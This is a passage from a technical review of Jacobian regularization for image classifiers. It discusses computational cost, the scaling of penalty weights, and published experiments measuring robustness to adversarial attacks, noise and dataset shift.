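Memory use rises because the framework must keep the first backward pass until the second differentiation. In the library's exact mode, it keeps one backward pass per class. Etmann's algorithm avoids this by processing the classes one at a time and deleting intermediate values, so it needs about as much memory as a penalty on a single class.

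*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) reports measurements for a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise step by step. Adding a penalty on a random sketch of the Jacobian, a compressed version of the matrix, raised the time per update from 272 to 1,046 milliseconds, a factor of 3.84. Peak memory rose by 16%, from 16.95 to 19.63 GiB. This penalty has a different purpose from the one for classifiers, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that related methods can more than double the time per update.

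For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, even storing an exact Jacobian can be impossible. *SCALAR* (2025) calculates the Jacobian's size for one module of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The module maps 1,024 positions with 768 values each to an output of the same size, so its full Jacobian has about 600 billion entries and takes up about 2.25 terabytes. A random vector for the same module has 786,432 entries and takes up about 3 megabytes. The calculation covers only storage, so it doesn't show how much a penalty would slow down a transformer's training.

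### Ways to reduce the cost

The simplest way to reduce the added training time is to apply the penalty only on every k-th step. If a step with the penalty takes r times as long as an ordinary one, training takes 1 + (r − 1)/k times as long as it would without the penalty, which is 1.02 times for r = 2 and k = 50. Tsyganov and colleagues tried k = 50 on CIFAR-100 with their penalty on the longest row of J. Accuracy rose by up to one percentage point, and the added time was negligible.

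Their result may not hold for the Frobenius penalty, which they did not test in this way. Applying the penalty on only one step in 50 also divides its average effect by 50, unless λ is raised to compensate. A much larger λ makes each penalty step more abrupt.

Penalizing only part of the network also reduces computation. Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, train networks that simulate physical systems such as the weather. They draw one random vector per batch and penalize the Jacobian of a map between hidden layers or, in a large model, of one selected block. Each product with the Jacobian then runs through that part alone. For a classifier, this would leave the sensitivity of the remaining layers unpenalized. Jakubovitz and Giryes instead apply the penalty only after ordinary training.

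The input-noise estimate, ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖²/σ², replaces the derivative with a difference, so it needs no gradient with respect to the input. Training still has to run the noisy input forward and differentiate through that second run, which brings the total to 4L − 2 multiplications, only one fewer than with a projection. The main practical advantage is that the framework never has to differentiate a backward pass.

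### Logits or probabilities

The estimator works equally well on the softmax probabilities, with v · p in place of v · z, but the two penalties produce different networks. Varga and colleagues compared the exact penalties on 2,000 digits and found 97.76% accuracy with logits and 97.63% with probabilities. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.05.

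The only significant difference in the experiment was between the projection on logits, at 97.79%, and the exact norm on probabilities. These two differ in both the output they regularize and the method of computation. Varga and colleagues also varied the number of training digits, and the probability version was consistently less accurate than the other regularizers they plotted. This result and the flattening of the softmax when predictions are confident weakly favor using logits, but only for clean accuracy on digits.

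### What a value of λ means

Published penalty weights apply to several different formulas. The table gives the term each source adds to the per-example loss and, where a fixed conversion exists, the equivalent weight on ‖J‖_F².

| Source | Added term | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | (λ/2)‖J‖_F² | λ/2 |
| Tsyganov and colleagues | λ‖J‖_F² | λ |
| Varga and colleagues, published code | λ‖vᵀJ‖², with Gaussian v | λ |
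| Varga and colleagues, written definition | λ‖vᵀJ‖, with Gaussian v divided by √C | none |
| Jakubovitz and Giryes | λ times the square root of the summed squared norms | none |

The loss in Hoffman and colleagues' paper includes the factor ½, as does the library, but the paper's pseudocode returns the squared norm without it. A program that multiplies this output by the paper's λ = 0.01 applies twice the intended penalty.

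No fixed factor converts the weight of a squared penalty into that of an unsquared one. The gradient of ‖J‖_F² is 2‖J‖_F times the gradient of ‖J‖_F, so the squared penalty weakens as the norm falls, while the unsquared one does not. A squared penalty with weight 0.005 has the same gradient as an unsquared one with weight 0.33 early in training, when the norm is 33, but with weight 0.011 by the end, when the norm is 1.1. An unsquared penalty that matches it early on is therefore 30 times as strong as the squared one by the end.

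The strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the inputs. The library's MNIST example subtracts the average from each pixel, divides by 0.3081 and differentiates with respect to the result. This makes ‖J‖_F² about a tenth of its value for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Hoffman and colleagues rescale CIFAR-10 pixels to run from −1 to 1, which divides the squared norm by only four. If they differentiate with respect to the rescaled pixels on both datasets, their λ = 0.01 penalizes the squared norm for the original pixels about 2.6 times as strongly on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST.

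### ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, the Jacobian J at x depends on the weights and on which hidden units are active. A small change to a bias normally leaves the same units active and J unchanged, so the penalty on logits has zero gradient with respect to every bias. A small change to a weight alters J, and J jumps if the change switches a unit on or off. The penalty is therefore discontinuous in the weights, although standard analyses of gradient descent assume a continuous loss.

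Etmann examined these jumps in a small network trained on 1,500 points of a sine curve. He varied one weight and one bias and held everything else fixed. At a single input, the slope of the network's output jumped as either parameter changed. When he averaged the penalty over a batch of 256 inputs, the jumps were more numerous but smaller and close together, so the gradient with respect to the weight became almost smooth. Varga and colleagues saw no training problems they could attribute to the jumps. They suggest that a single update changes the set of active units only slightly.

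The penalty's gradient also contains no information about the effect of units switching on or off, and averaging does not correct this. For example, the network f(x) = max(0, x − b) has slope 1 for inputs above b and 0 for inputs below it. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared slope is 1 − b. Raising b would lower this penalty, but the gradient with respect to b is zero at every input except x = b, so its average over a batch is also zero. Gradient descent on the penalty alone would therefore never move b, although in a full classifier the classification loss still changes the biases.

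Smooth activations such as tanh, which Hoffman and colleagues used on MNIST, avoid both the jumps and the missing gradients. Penalizing the Jacobian of the probabilities also gives the biases a gradient, because the slope of the softmax depends on the logits, but the penalty still jumps in a ReLU network.

The difference form ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖²/σ² removes the jumps because a ReLU network's output is continuous in its weights and biases. It also gives the biases a gradient whenever the noise moves the input into a region with different active units, but its average then no longer equals ‖J(x)‖_F². Walker and colleagues describe their penalty in this form, but they assume the noise is small enough to keep the input in its original region, where the biases have no gradient.

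## Experiments with adversarial attacks

The margin bound holds only to first order, so measuring how much protection the Jacobian penalty gives requires attacking trained networks. In early tests, the penalty did better than weak forms of adversarial training, but stronger forms have since done much better than the penalty.

### DeepFool, FGSM and JSMA

Jakubovitz and Giryes attacked their networks with three methods, each of which measures perturbations in a different norm.

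DeepFool perturbs an image by stepping repeatedly toward the nearest linearized decision boundary, measured in the L2 norm, until the predicted label changes. It doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so robustness is measured by the perturbation's L2 norm divided by the image's, averaged over the test images, instead of by accuracy. DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary, so this average may overstate the true margins.

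The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works in L∞. It takes a single step,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The step moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear, no other perturbation within the same L∞ limit would raise it more.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is designed to minimize the number of changed pixels, known as the L0 norm of the perturbation. At each step, it uses derivatives to find the pixel that would move the prediction most toward a wrong class, then changes that pixel.

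Jakubovitz and Giryes used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for MNIST. They used eight convolutional and two fully connected layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs instead of ten. They trained each network normally, then continued training with the penalty, at a weight of 0.1 for MNIST, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for CIFAR-100. The table gives clean accuracy and the relative DeepFool distance.

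| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 | 59.64% | 0.0061 |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 0.224 | 88.88% | 0.0123 | 60.67% | 0.0123 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 0.234 | 88.56% | 0.0143 | 62.55% | 0.0076 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 0.290 | 88.91% | 0.0208 | not tested | not tested |
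| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0342 | 59.20% | 0.0155 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 0.363 | 88.49% | 0.0603 | 60.38% | 0.0334 |

The Jacobian penalty alone increased the DeepFool distance by 66% on MNIST, and by factors of 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on all three datasets. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical digit image has an L2 length of about 9.4, so the MNIST distances correspond to perturbations of roughly 1.9 without the penalty and 3.2 with it. The networks trained on photographs remained far easier to fool. Even with the penalty, DeepFool had to change a CIFAR-10 image by only 3.4% of its length.

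The MNIST comparison slightly favors the Jacobian penalty because its figures come from adding the penalty after ordinary training, while those for the loss-gradient and Cross-Lipschitz penalties come from applying them throughout training. When Jakubovitz and Giryes also added these two penalties after ordinary training, the distances rose to 0.240 and 0.300, but the ranking did not change.

The adversarial training used for MNIST is a poor standard of comparison, because the network became less robust as the share of adversarial examples in each batch grew. Jakubovitz and Giryes made the training examples with DeepFool, which stops as soon as the label changes, so the examples lie just across a decision boundary. With these examples as 10% of each batch, the distance was 0.237. At 50% it was 0.187, which is worse than with ordinary training.

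On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone had almost no effect on the distance, but adding it to the Jacobian penalty raised the distance from 0.0342 to 0.0603. This may be because an attack has to move an image farther to fool a penalized network, and so produces harder training examples.

Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried penalizing the Jacobian of an earlier layer's output instead of the logits. On MNIST, the DeepFool distance was 0.342 when they penalized the Jacobian of the logits, 0.282 for the second-to-last layer's output, and 0.232 for the layer before that. They suggest that the later layers, which the penalty on an earlier layer doesn't constrain, compensate by amplifying what the earlier layers have damped.

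Jakubovitz and Giryes also evaluated the penalty at points other than the original training images, including attacked images and points where the norm of J is largest. The original images gave the best results. This is surprising because the exact margin theorem requires J to be small throughout a neighborhood of the image, not just at the image. They leave the explanation to future work.

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network trained with the Jacobian penalty was more accurate under FGSM attacks than networks trained with either of the other two penalties or with adversarial training. Combining the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training improved accuracy further. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training alone improved accuracy under small FGSM perturbations but reduced it under large ones.

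The one clear exception was JSMA on MNIST, where the Jacobian penalty did worse than the loss-gradient penalty, though better than the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty gave the best results against JSMA. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute the MNIST result to the mismatch between the penalty's L2 norm and JSMA's L0 norm, but the same mismatch exists on CIFAR-10, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

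### PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a small step size. Whenever the image leaves the allowed region around the original, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point. PGD has L∞ and L2 versions. It recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow bends in the loss that FGSM misses. Jakubovitz and Giryes cite PGD but did not test their networks against it.

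Hoffman and colleagues ran PGD with L∞ steps of 1/255. The attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255 on MNIST and up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimizes the sum of the perturbation's squared L2 norm and a term that is positive until the network makes the intended error. A constant c weights the second term, and the attack repeats the search with different values of c to find the shortest perturbation that works. In their comparison, Carlini-Wagner found shorter perturbations than PGD, and PGD found shorter ones than FGSM.

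On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues compared small convolutional networks that all used weight decay and dropout. The network with the Jacobian penalty was more accurate under both PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks than the network with adversarial training, and combining the two methods gave higher accuracy than either alone. They also varied the penalty weight on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and report that the penalty could typically double the distance an attack needed to succeed without much loss of clean accuracy.

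The adversarial training used single FGSM steps, with an amplitude drawn at random between 0 and 0.01 for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The PGD attacker on MNIST could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125. This is more than 12 times the largest perturbation in training and 25 times the average, so the network was not trained to resist perturbations of that size.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that the penalty beats single-step adversarial training that uses very small perturbations and takes a similar amount of computation, but not that it beats adversarial training in general. A fair test of adversarial training as a defense would use training perturbations about as large as the attacker's.

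On CIFAR-10, Hoffman and colleagues tested a plain convolutional network and ResNet-18. They kept the MNIST settings, including λ = 0.01, without tuning them. The penalty still helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under PGD, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave mixed results once the attack had reduced accuracy to a low level.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this may be an artifact of the PGD attack. PGD's simple search overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the penalty may smooth the loss enough to make that search more efficient. PGD would then overstate the robustness of the unpenalized networks more than that of the penalized ones. The Carlini-Wagner results fit this explanation, but they are more reliable for the plain network, where the attack fooled nearly every image. On ResNet-18, the attack failed on some images at any distance,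 and its settings had not been carefully tuned.

The ImageNet test used ResNet-18 with no penalty and with λ = 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001. The penalty made the network more robust to both PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. Hoffman and colleagues call these results preliminary because they trained only one network per penalty weight. To compensate, they used 10,000 test images for the Carlini-Wagner attack instead of the usual 1,000. This reduces the sampling error for each network but does not measure how much results vary between training runs. They also did not compare these networks with an adversarially trained one.

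### Comparison with stronger adversarial training

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) ran a more demanding comparison in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They mainly studied a different regularizer and included the Jacobian penalty, estimated with one random projection, as a baseline. For adversarial training, they used PGD and trained one network per L2 limit. They then attacked every network with 40 steps of PGD in both L2 and L∞.

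The CIFAR-10 experiments used a Wide ResNet with 36.5 million parameters. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy at four attack limits. The L2 limits of 80/255 and 320/255 are about 0.31 and 1.25.

| Training | Clean | L2, 0.31 | L2, 1.25 | L∞, 4/255 | L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Jacobian penalty, lighter | 85.41% | 58.96% | 3.32% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
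| Jacobian penalty, heavier | 78.93% | 61.41% | 8.35% | 42.22% | 11.23% |
| Adversarial training, L2 limit 0.31 | 90.34% | 75.14% | 20.44% | 59.43% | 25.37% |
| Adversarial training, L2 limit 1.25 | 76.04% | 67.57% | 58.29% | 59.05% | 38.40% |

The penalty makes the network more robust. Under the 4/255 attack, the heavier penalty raised accuracy from under 1% to 42%. But adversarial training with the smaller limit had higher accuracy than both penalized networks, on clean data and under all four attacks. Adversarial training with the larger limit had roughly the same clean accuracy as the heavier penalty, but kept 38% accuracy under the 8/255 attack, compared with 11% for the penalty. The L∞ attacks even put adversarial training at a disadvantage, because it had used only L2 perturbations.

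The two L2 columns suggest a reason. When the attacker's limit grows from 0.31 to 1.25, the accuracy of the more heavily penalized network falls from 61% to 8%. The accuracy of the network trained against the smaller perturbations falls from 75% to 20%, but that of the network trained against the larger ones falls only from 68% to 58%. The penalty controls J at the training images, while adversarial training lowers the loss at points as far away as its attack can reach, and only the last of these networks was trained on points at a distance of 1.25.

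These results are compatible with the near-tripling of the DeepFool distance on CIFAR-10, because that distance can grow by a large factor and still leave most images within reach of a standard attack. With Jakubovitz and Giryes's penalized network, changing an image's classification took a perturbation of 3.4% of the image's L2 norm on average. A typical CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 30 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so moving every value by 8/255 changes it by about 6% of its norm.

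The gap was smaller on MNIST. With an L∞ limit of 0.1, ordinary training kept 79% accuracy, the penalty 91%, and the two adversarially trained networks 94% and 97%. With a limit of 0.2, accuracy was 9%, 61%, 76% and 73%, in the same order. At 0.3, all four were below 11%. Hoffman and colleagues' MNIST test used a limit of 32/255, which lies between 0.1 and 0.2. In that range, adversarial training with larger perturbations and more steps outperforms the penalty, which reverses their ranking.

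Noack and colleagues ran each attack from three random starting points and averaged the three accuracies. An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed on each image, so every network's true robust accuracy is probably somewhat lower than these averages.

Adversarial training has also improved greatly since 2019. The usual test is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks for L∞ or L2. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. By 2024, the best adversarially trained networks exceeded 70% accuracy under this test on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255. They were larger than the 2019 networks and used much more training data, so their accuracy is not a matched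 comparison with the Jacobian penalty.

The penalty's main remaining advantage over adversarial training is speed. A training step with the randomly projected penalty takes about twice as long as an ordinary step, while one with seven steps of PGD, as Noack and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, takes about eight times as long.

### The direction of the gradients

In a linear model without offsets, the margin depends on the direction of the rows of J, not their size. Noack and colleagues provide evidence that direction matters in deep networks too.

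Interpretation Regularization acts only on the row of the Jacobian J for the correct class. It penalizes the length of that row and rewards a small angle between the row and a target map, which marks the pixels that matter for the class. The target maps came from the gradients of an adversarially trained network. The best version averaged the gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image and set values near the mean to zero.

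This method beat the Jacobian penalty on every attack. On CIFAR-10, at 79% clean accuracy, its accuracy under the 8/255 attack was 18.8%, compared with 11.2% for the penalty. Yet the penalized networks had smaller Jacobian norms. Noack and colleagues matched the networks on validation loss but did not compare their logit gaps, so part of the difference in norms may reflect only the scale of the logits.

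In a second, more direct test of the same question on MNIST, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in each target map and trained new networks on the shuffled maps. As they shuffled more pixels, the gradients became smaller, but accuracy under attack fell. If only gradient size mattered, accuracy should have risen.

The target maps came from a network that was already robust, so the method partly copies that network's robustness. With maps from an ordinary network, the method did worse than the Jacobian penalty in nearly every test. For this reason, Noack and colleagues do not propose it as a practical defense. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) avoids using a robust teacher by training the Jacobian to resemble natural images.

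### Penalties matched to the attack

The Frobenius norm suits an L2 attack better than an L∞ attack. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, derive a suitable penalty for each by bounding the loss under attack. For an L2 perturbation e of length at most ε, the first-order increase in the loss is ∇ℓ · e, which is at most ε‖∇ℓ‖. The cross-entropy changes by at most √2 times the distance that the logits move, so ‖∇ℓ‖ ≤ √2‖J‖_F. Since √2a ≤ ½ + a² for any number a,

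loss under attack ≤ ℓ + ε/2 + ε‖J‖_F²

to first order. The term ε/2 is a constant, so minimizing this bound is the same as training with the Jacobian penalty at λ = ε. For an L∞ attack, the same reasoning gives

loss under attack ≤ ℓ + ε Σ_(c,i) |J_ci|

and the penalty becomes the sum of the absolute entries of J.

Both bounds are loose. For an L2 attack of length 1.5, the first would require λ = 1.5, far above the weights that researchers use on MNIST. Wu and Li therefore multiply each penalty by an adjustable factor, because they expect the unadjusted penalties to be too strong. With that factor, the regularized loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, even to first order. In their MNIST experiments, the loss under PGD still fell as training reduced the regularized loss, which supports using the penalty as a substitute for the loss under attack, at least on an easy dataset.

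The sum of the Jacobian's absolute entries is harder to compute than its Frobenius norm. Hoffman and colleagues considered the sum but chose the Frobenius norm, whose square is a trace and can therefore be estimated with random projections. They note that the sum is at most √(IC) times the Frobenius norm, so a penalty on one also limits the other. For a digit classifier, this factor is about 89, so a Frobenius penalty limits the effect of an L∞ attack only loosely.

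Tsyganov and colleagues compared penalties on four norms of J, using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. One of the four, the infinity norm, is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix. They estimated the Frobenius norm with one product of J and a vector, the spectral and infinity norms with three each, and their own norm with five.

Tsyganov and colleagues' norm is the length of the longest row, but in these experiments they write J with one row per input value, so in the convention used here they penalize the longest column of J. Its length is the most that the logits can change per unit change in a single input value. To first order, a perturbation changes the logits by at most this length times the sum of the perturbation's absolute changes. The penalty therefore suits defense against attacks on a few pixels, but they tested it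 only against L∞ attacks.

The PGD attack took two steps and could change each pixel by up to 2/255. On TinyImageNet, accuracy under this attack was 20.2% without a penalty, 20.7% with the Frobenius penalty, 20.0% with the spectral penalty, 19.7% with the infinity-norm penalty and 23.4% with the paper's own penalty. Only the last is a clear improvement, because the other differences are within the variation between the three runs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD rose from 11.7% without a penalty to 13.3% with the Frobenius penalty and 14.5% with the paper's own. Under FGSM on CIFAR-100, the Frobenius penalty lowered accuracy slightly, from 24.4% to 23.5%.

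These gains are much smaller than the 41 points that Noack and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, even though the attack was much milder. The penalty weight may explain much of the difference. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.7% with the Frobenius penalty and 75.5% without it, which suggests a light penalty, whereas Noack and colleagues' penalties lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 16 points. The comparison of norms may therefore differ at penalty weights that make the networks substantially more robust. Tsyganov and colleagues, like the other groups that reported robust accuracies here, tested convolutional networks, so the results may not carry over to transformers.

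### Universal perturbations

An attacker who cannot compute a new perturbation for every image may use one universal perturbation on all of them. The Jacobian penalty is well suited to this threat. If the attacker adds the same small e to every image, the average squared change in the logits is, to first order,

average of ‖J(x)e‖² = eᵀ(average of J(x)ᵀJ(x))e ≤ ‖e‖² · average of ‖J(x)‖_F²

The penalty directly reduces the last factor. The average is also harder for the attacker to exploit than any single Jacobian, because different images usually have different worst directions.

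If two images have Jacobians [[3, 0], [0, 1]] and [[1, 0], [0, 3]], an attacker who chooses a separate perturbation of length 0.1 for each can produce a squared output change of 0.09 in both. A single perturbation of the same length applied to both images produces an average squared output change of 0.05, whatever its direction.

*Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) uses Jacobians computed on the data to derive upper bounds on how effective universal perturbations can be. It also tests the penalty on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images in the same format). The penalty made the networks up to four times as robust to universal perturbations while preserving their performance on clean images. *Jacobian ensembles improve robustness trade-offs to adversarial attacks*, by Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues,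 extends the approach to ensembles of networks.

A universal attack is weaker than one that adapts to each image, so this factor of four does not apply to PGD or Carlini-Wagner. Both datasets are also easy. The result is most relevant when an attacker must prepare a perturbation in advance, such as a pattern on a camera lens.

### When gradients mislead an attack

FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner all use derivatives to determine how to change the image. If the derivatives are zero, or point away from the nearest boundary, these attacks can fail even though an adversarial example lies close by. The measured accuracy then overstates the network's robustness.

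Hoffman and colleagues encountered this with another defense, defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a number called the temperature (100 in their experiments). The network appeared robust to FGSM and PGD when they attacked it without this division, but it was fragile once they restored the division. The likely cause is rounding. A logit gap of 4 after division by 100 is a gap of 400 without it, so the loss gradient contains factors of about e^(−400). Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds these to zero, which leaves FGSM without a gradient sign to use.

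The Jacobian penalty is unlikely to cause this particular failure, because it tends to shrink the logits. But it flattens the network most strongly at the training images, and probably at similar test images, where attacks start. FGSM takes its entire direction from the gradient at the starting image. The results most likely to overstate robustness are therefore the FGSM results of Jakubovitz and Giryes and the FGSM and two-step PGD results of Tsyganov and colleagues. DeepFool recomputes its linear approximation of the network at every step, but it can still miss a closer decision boundary.

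In Hoffman and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments, the Carlini-Wagner attack fails on some images no matter how large the perturbation is allowed to be. This must be due to a flaw in the attack, because an attacker with no limit on the perturbation can always succeed by turning the image into one of another class.

This objection applies less to the low accuracies that Noack and colleagues report for the penalty. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so the network with 11% accuracy under the 8/255 attack would have at most 11% under a perfect one. The 38% they report for adversarial training is also an upper bound, so a better attack could narrow the gap. An attack that uses no gradients, such as the random search in AutoAttack, would help check both figures, but they did not run one.

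## Experiments with noise, image corruptions and new datasets

By the noise identity, the Jacobian penalty should help most against weak noise that is equally strong in all directions, such as faint sensor noise. The effect of blur, fog or a change of camera depends on J in a few particular directions, and the classification loss may keep J large in those directions.

These changes are also large. Halving the contrast of an MNIST digit around mid-gray, if its pixels are all black or white, changes each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is an L2 distance of 7. The DeepFool perturbations that fooled the MNIST network Jakubovitz and Giryes trained with the penalty had an average L2 distance of about 3.2. A network may well classify the faded digit correctly, since the change need not point toward a decision boundary, but a first-order argument can't establish that it will.

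### White noise

Hoffman and colleagues trained networks on clean images, then added Gaussian noise to every pixel of the test images and clipped the results to [0, 1]. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty preserved accuracy better than weight decay, dropout or no regularization. The penalty reduced ‖J‖_F by a factor of about 30, so weak noise moves the logits about 30 times less than in the unregularized network, although part of that factor may only reflect smaller logits.

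The MNIST comparison favors the penalty, because Hoffman and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 partly for robustness to this noise but took the weight decay and dropout settings from reference implementations. CIFAR-10 is a fairer test, since they reused the MNIST settings. The penalty again improved robustness to noise, both in a plain convolutional network and in ResNet-18. In the plain network, it lowered ‖J‖_F from 115 to 4.0, while dropout raised it to 184.

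Because of the clipping, the noise on digits differs slightly from the noise in the identity. A black pixel can only become brighter, and noise of standard deviation σ brightens it by 0.4σ on average. Most of a digit image is black, so the noise lightens the background as well as adding speckle. If m is the average change to the image, the mean squared change in the logits gains a term ‖Jm‖². The penalty limits this term only through the worst-case bound ‖Jm‖ ≤ ‖J‖_F‖m‖.

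On ImageNet, the penalty did not visibly improve ResNet-18's robustness to white noise. It was strong enough to have some effect, since it made the same networks more robust to attacks. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that ResNet-18 is already robust to white noise without the penalty, but neither they nor the later studies of Jacobian penalties on noisy or unfamiliar data tested this.

A linear approximation makes the hypothesis plausible. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ shifts the difference between two logits by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖J_y − J_k‖. If the linearized boundary lies at distance d, the noise crosses it only when a standard normal variable exceeds d/σ. For d = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, this happens about three times in ten million draws, even though the noise on the 150,528 values of an ImageNet input has a length of about 39, or 78 times the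 distance to the boundary. An attack can therefore fool a network whose errors under noise are already so rare that shrinking J barely reduces them.

### From MNIST to USPS digits

Hoffman and colleagues also tested their MNIST networks on 2,007 handwritten digits from the USPS dataset, after enlarging the images from 16 by 16 to 28 by 28 pixels. They reported accuracies averaged over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

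| Training on MNIST | ‖J‖_F on MNIST test images | USPS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 32.9 | 80.4 ± 0.7% |
| Dropout | 21.5 | 81.9 ± 1.4% |
| Weight decay | 4.6 | 83.3 ± 0.8% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 81.3 ± 0.9% |
| All three combined | 1.2 | 85.7 ± 1.0% |

The penalty alone raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, or about 18 images. Combining the two intervals gives a range of roughly −0.2 to 2.0 points for the difference, so the experiment does not establish that the penalty helps by itself. Weight decay clearly raised accuracy, by 1.8 to 4.0 points, and beat the penalty by 0.8 to 3.2 points.

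Combining weight decay, dropout and the Jacobian penalty gave the highest accuracy on USPS, 85.7%, but Hoffman and colleagues report no run with only weight decay and dropout, so the penalty's contribution to that result is unknown. The norm of J also predicts accuracy on USPS poorly. The network trained with the penalty alone has almost the same norm as the one trained with all three regularizers, but their accuracies differ by 4.4 points.

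### Training on noisy inputs

Adding noise to the training images is the obvious alternative to the penalty, and Gu and Rigazio found that it gave much of the benefit of their layer-by-layer version. For weak noise, the two methods are closely related. As with denoising autoencoders, the noise adds σ²/2 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input. In a ReLU network, the logits are linear near x, so all of this curvature comes from the cross-entropy. The average loss under noise is then approximately

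ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) Σ_c p_c ‖J_c − J̄‖²

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c and J̄ = Σ_k p_k J_k is the average row of J, weighted by those probabilities.

Weak noise adds a Jacobian penalty whose weights depend on the prediction. When all C probabilities are equal, it equals the ordinary Jacobian penalty on mean-subtracted logits with λ = σ²/(2C), which is 0.0005 for ten classes and σ = 0.1. Like the weights in the loss-gradient penalty, these weights shrink as the network becomes confident. With two classes, the same J contributes about one-fourteenth as much at a logit gap of 4 as when the classes are equally likely, whereas the ordinary penalty on logits does not depend on confidence.

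*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) instead describes Gaussian noise as a curvature penalty and attributes Jacobian regularization to impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. But for cross-entropy, the formula shows that the curvature of the loss includes the squared gradients of the logits, so Gaussian noise also penalizes J.

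Wiemann and colleagues' argument about impulse noise is weaker. If the noise replaces each pixel with probability s, the image x moves on average by s(½ − x), toward a uniform gray, and the first-order change in the loss is s(½ − x) · ∇ℓ. This change can be negative, so training can lower it by making the loss fall as the image fades, without shortening the gradient. They relate it to the gradient's length only through an upper bound. They also replace up to 65% of the pixels, which is far too many for an expansion around the clean image.

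With strong noise, the penalty and noise training differ even for a network with one input. In the earlier example, the logit gap is 4 at x = 0, falls gently until x = 0.1, then falls steeply and reaches zero just below x = 0.2. The penalty at x = 0 depends only on the gentle slope. With σ = 0.03, only about one noise draw in 2,300 lands beyond x = 0.1, so training on the noise adds almost nothing to the penalty's effect. With σ = 0.2, 31% of draws land beyond x = 0.1 and 16% are misclassified. Training on this stronger noise would push the steep part away from the example, which the penalty would not do.

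Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, point out that training with strong noise can reduce clean accuracy, because it forces the network to give the same label to a clean image and a heavily corrupted one. They also warn that images with many pixels may need many noisy copies. They instead use an approximate formula to average the logits over the noise, then apply the loss to the averages. In most of their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this made networks more robust to noise than adding 3 to 21 noisy copies of the dataset did.

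Averaging the logits first removes the Jacobian term from the expansion. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the average logits under noise equal the clean logits, so the regularizer has no effect unless the noise reaches a region with different active units. The regularizer's success is therefore evidence that a network can become robust to noise without a direct penalty on J at the training images.

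*Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023) compares noise training with the Jacobian penalty in networks that denoise images rather than classify them. Under worst-case perturbations, both methods had errors close to that of adversarial training, and weight decay did worse. When tuned for large perturbations, noise training smoothed the images, but the Jacobian penalty did not. The penalty needed about 1.4 times as much memory and four times as much time per epoch. If classifiers showed the same difference in memory and time, noise training would be the better choice wherever the two methods give similar robustness.

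### Standard corruption benchmarks

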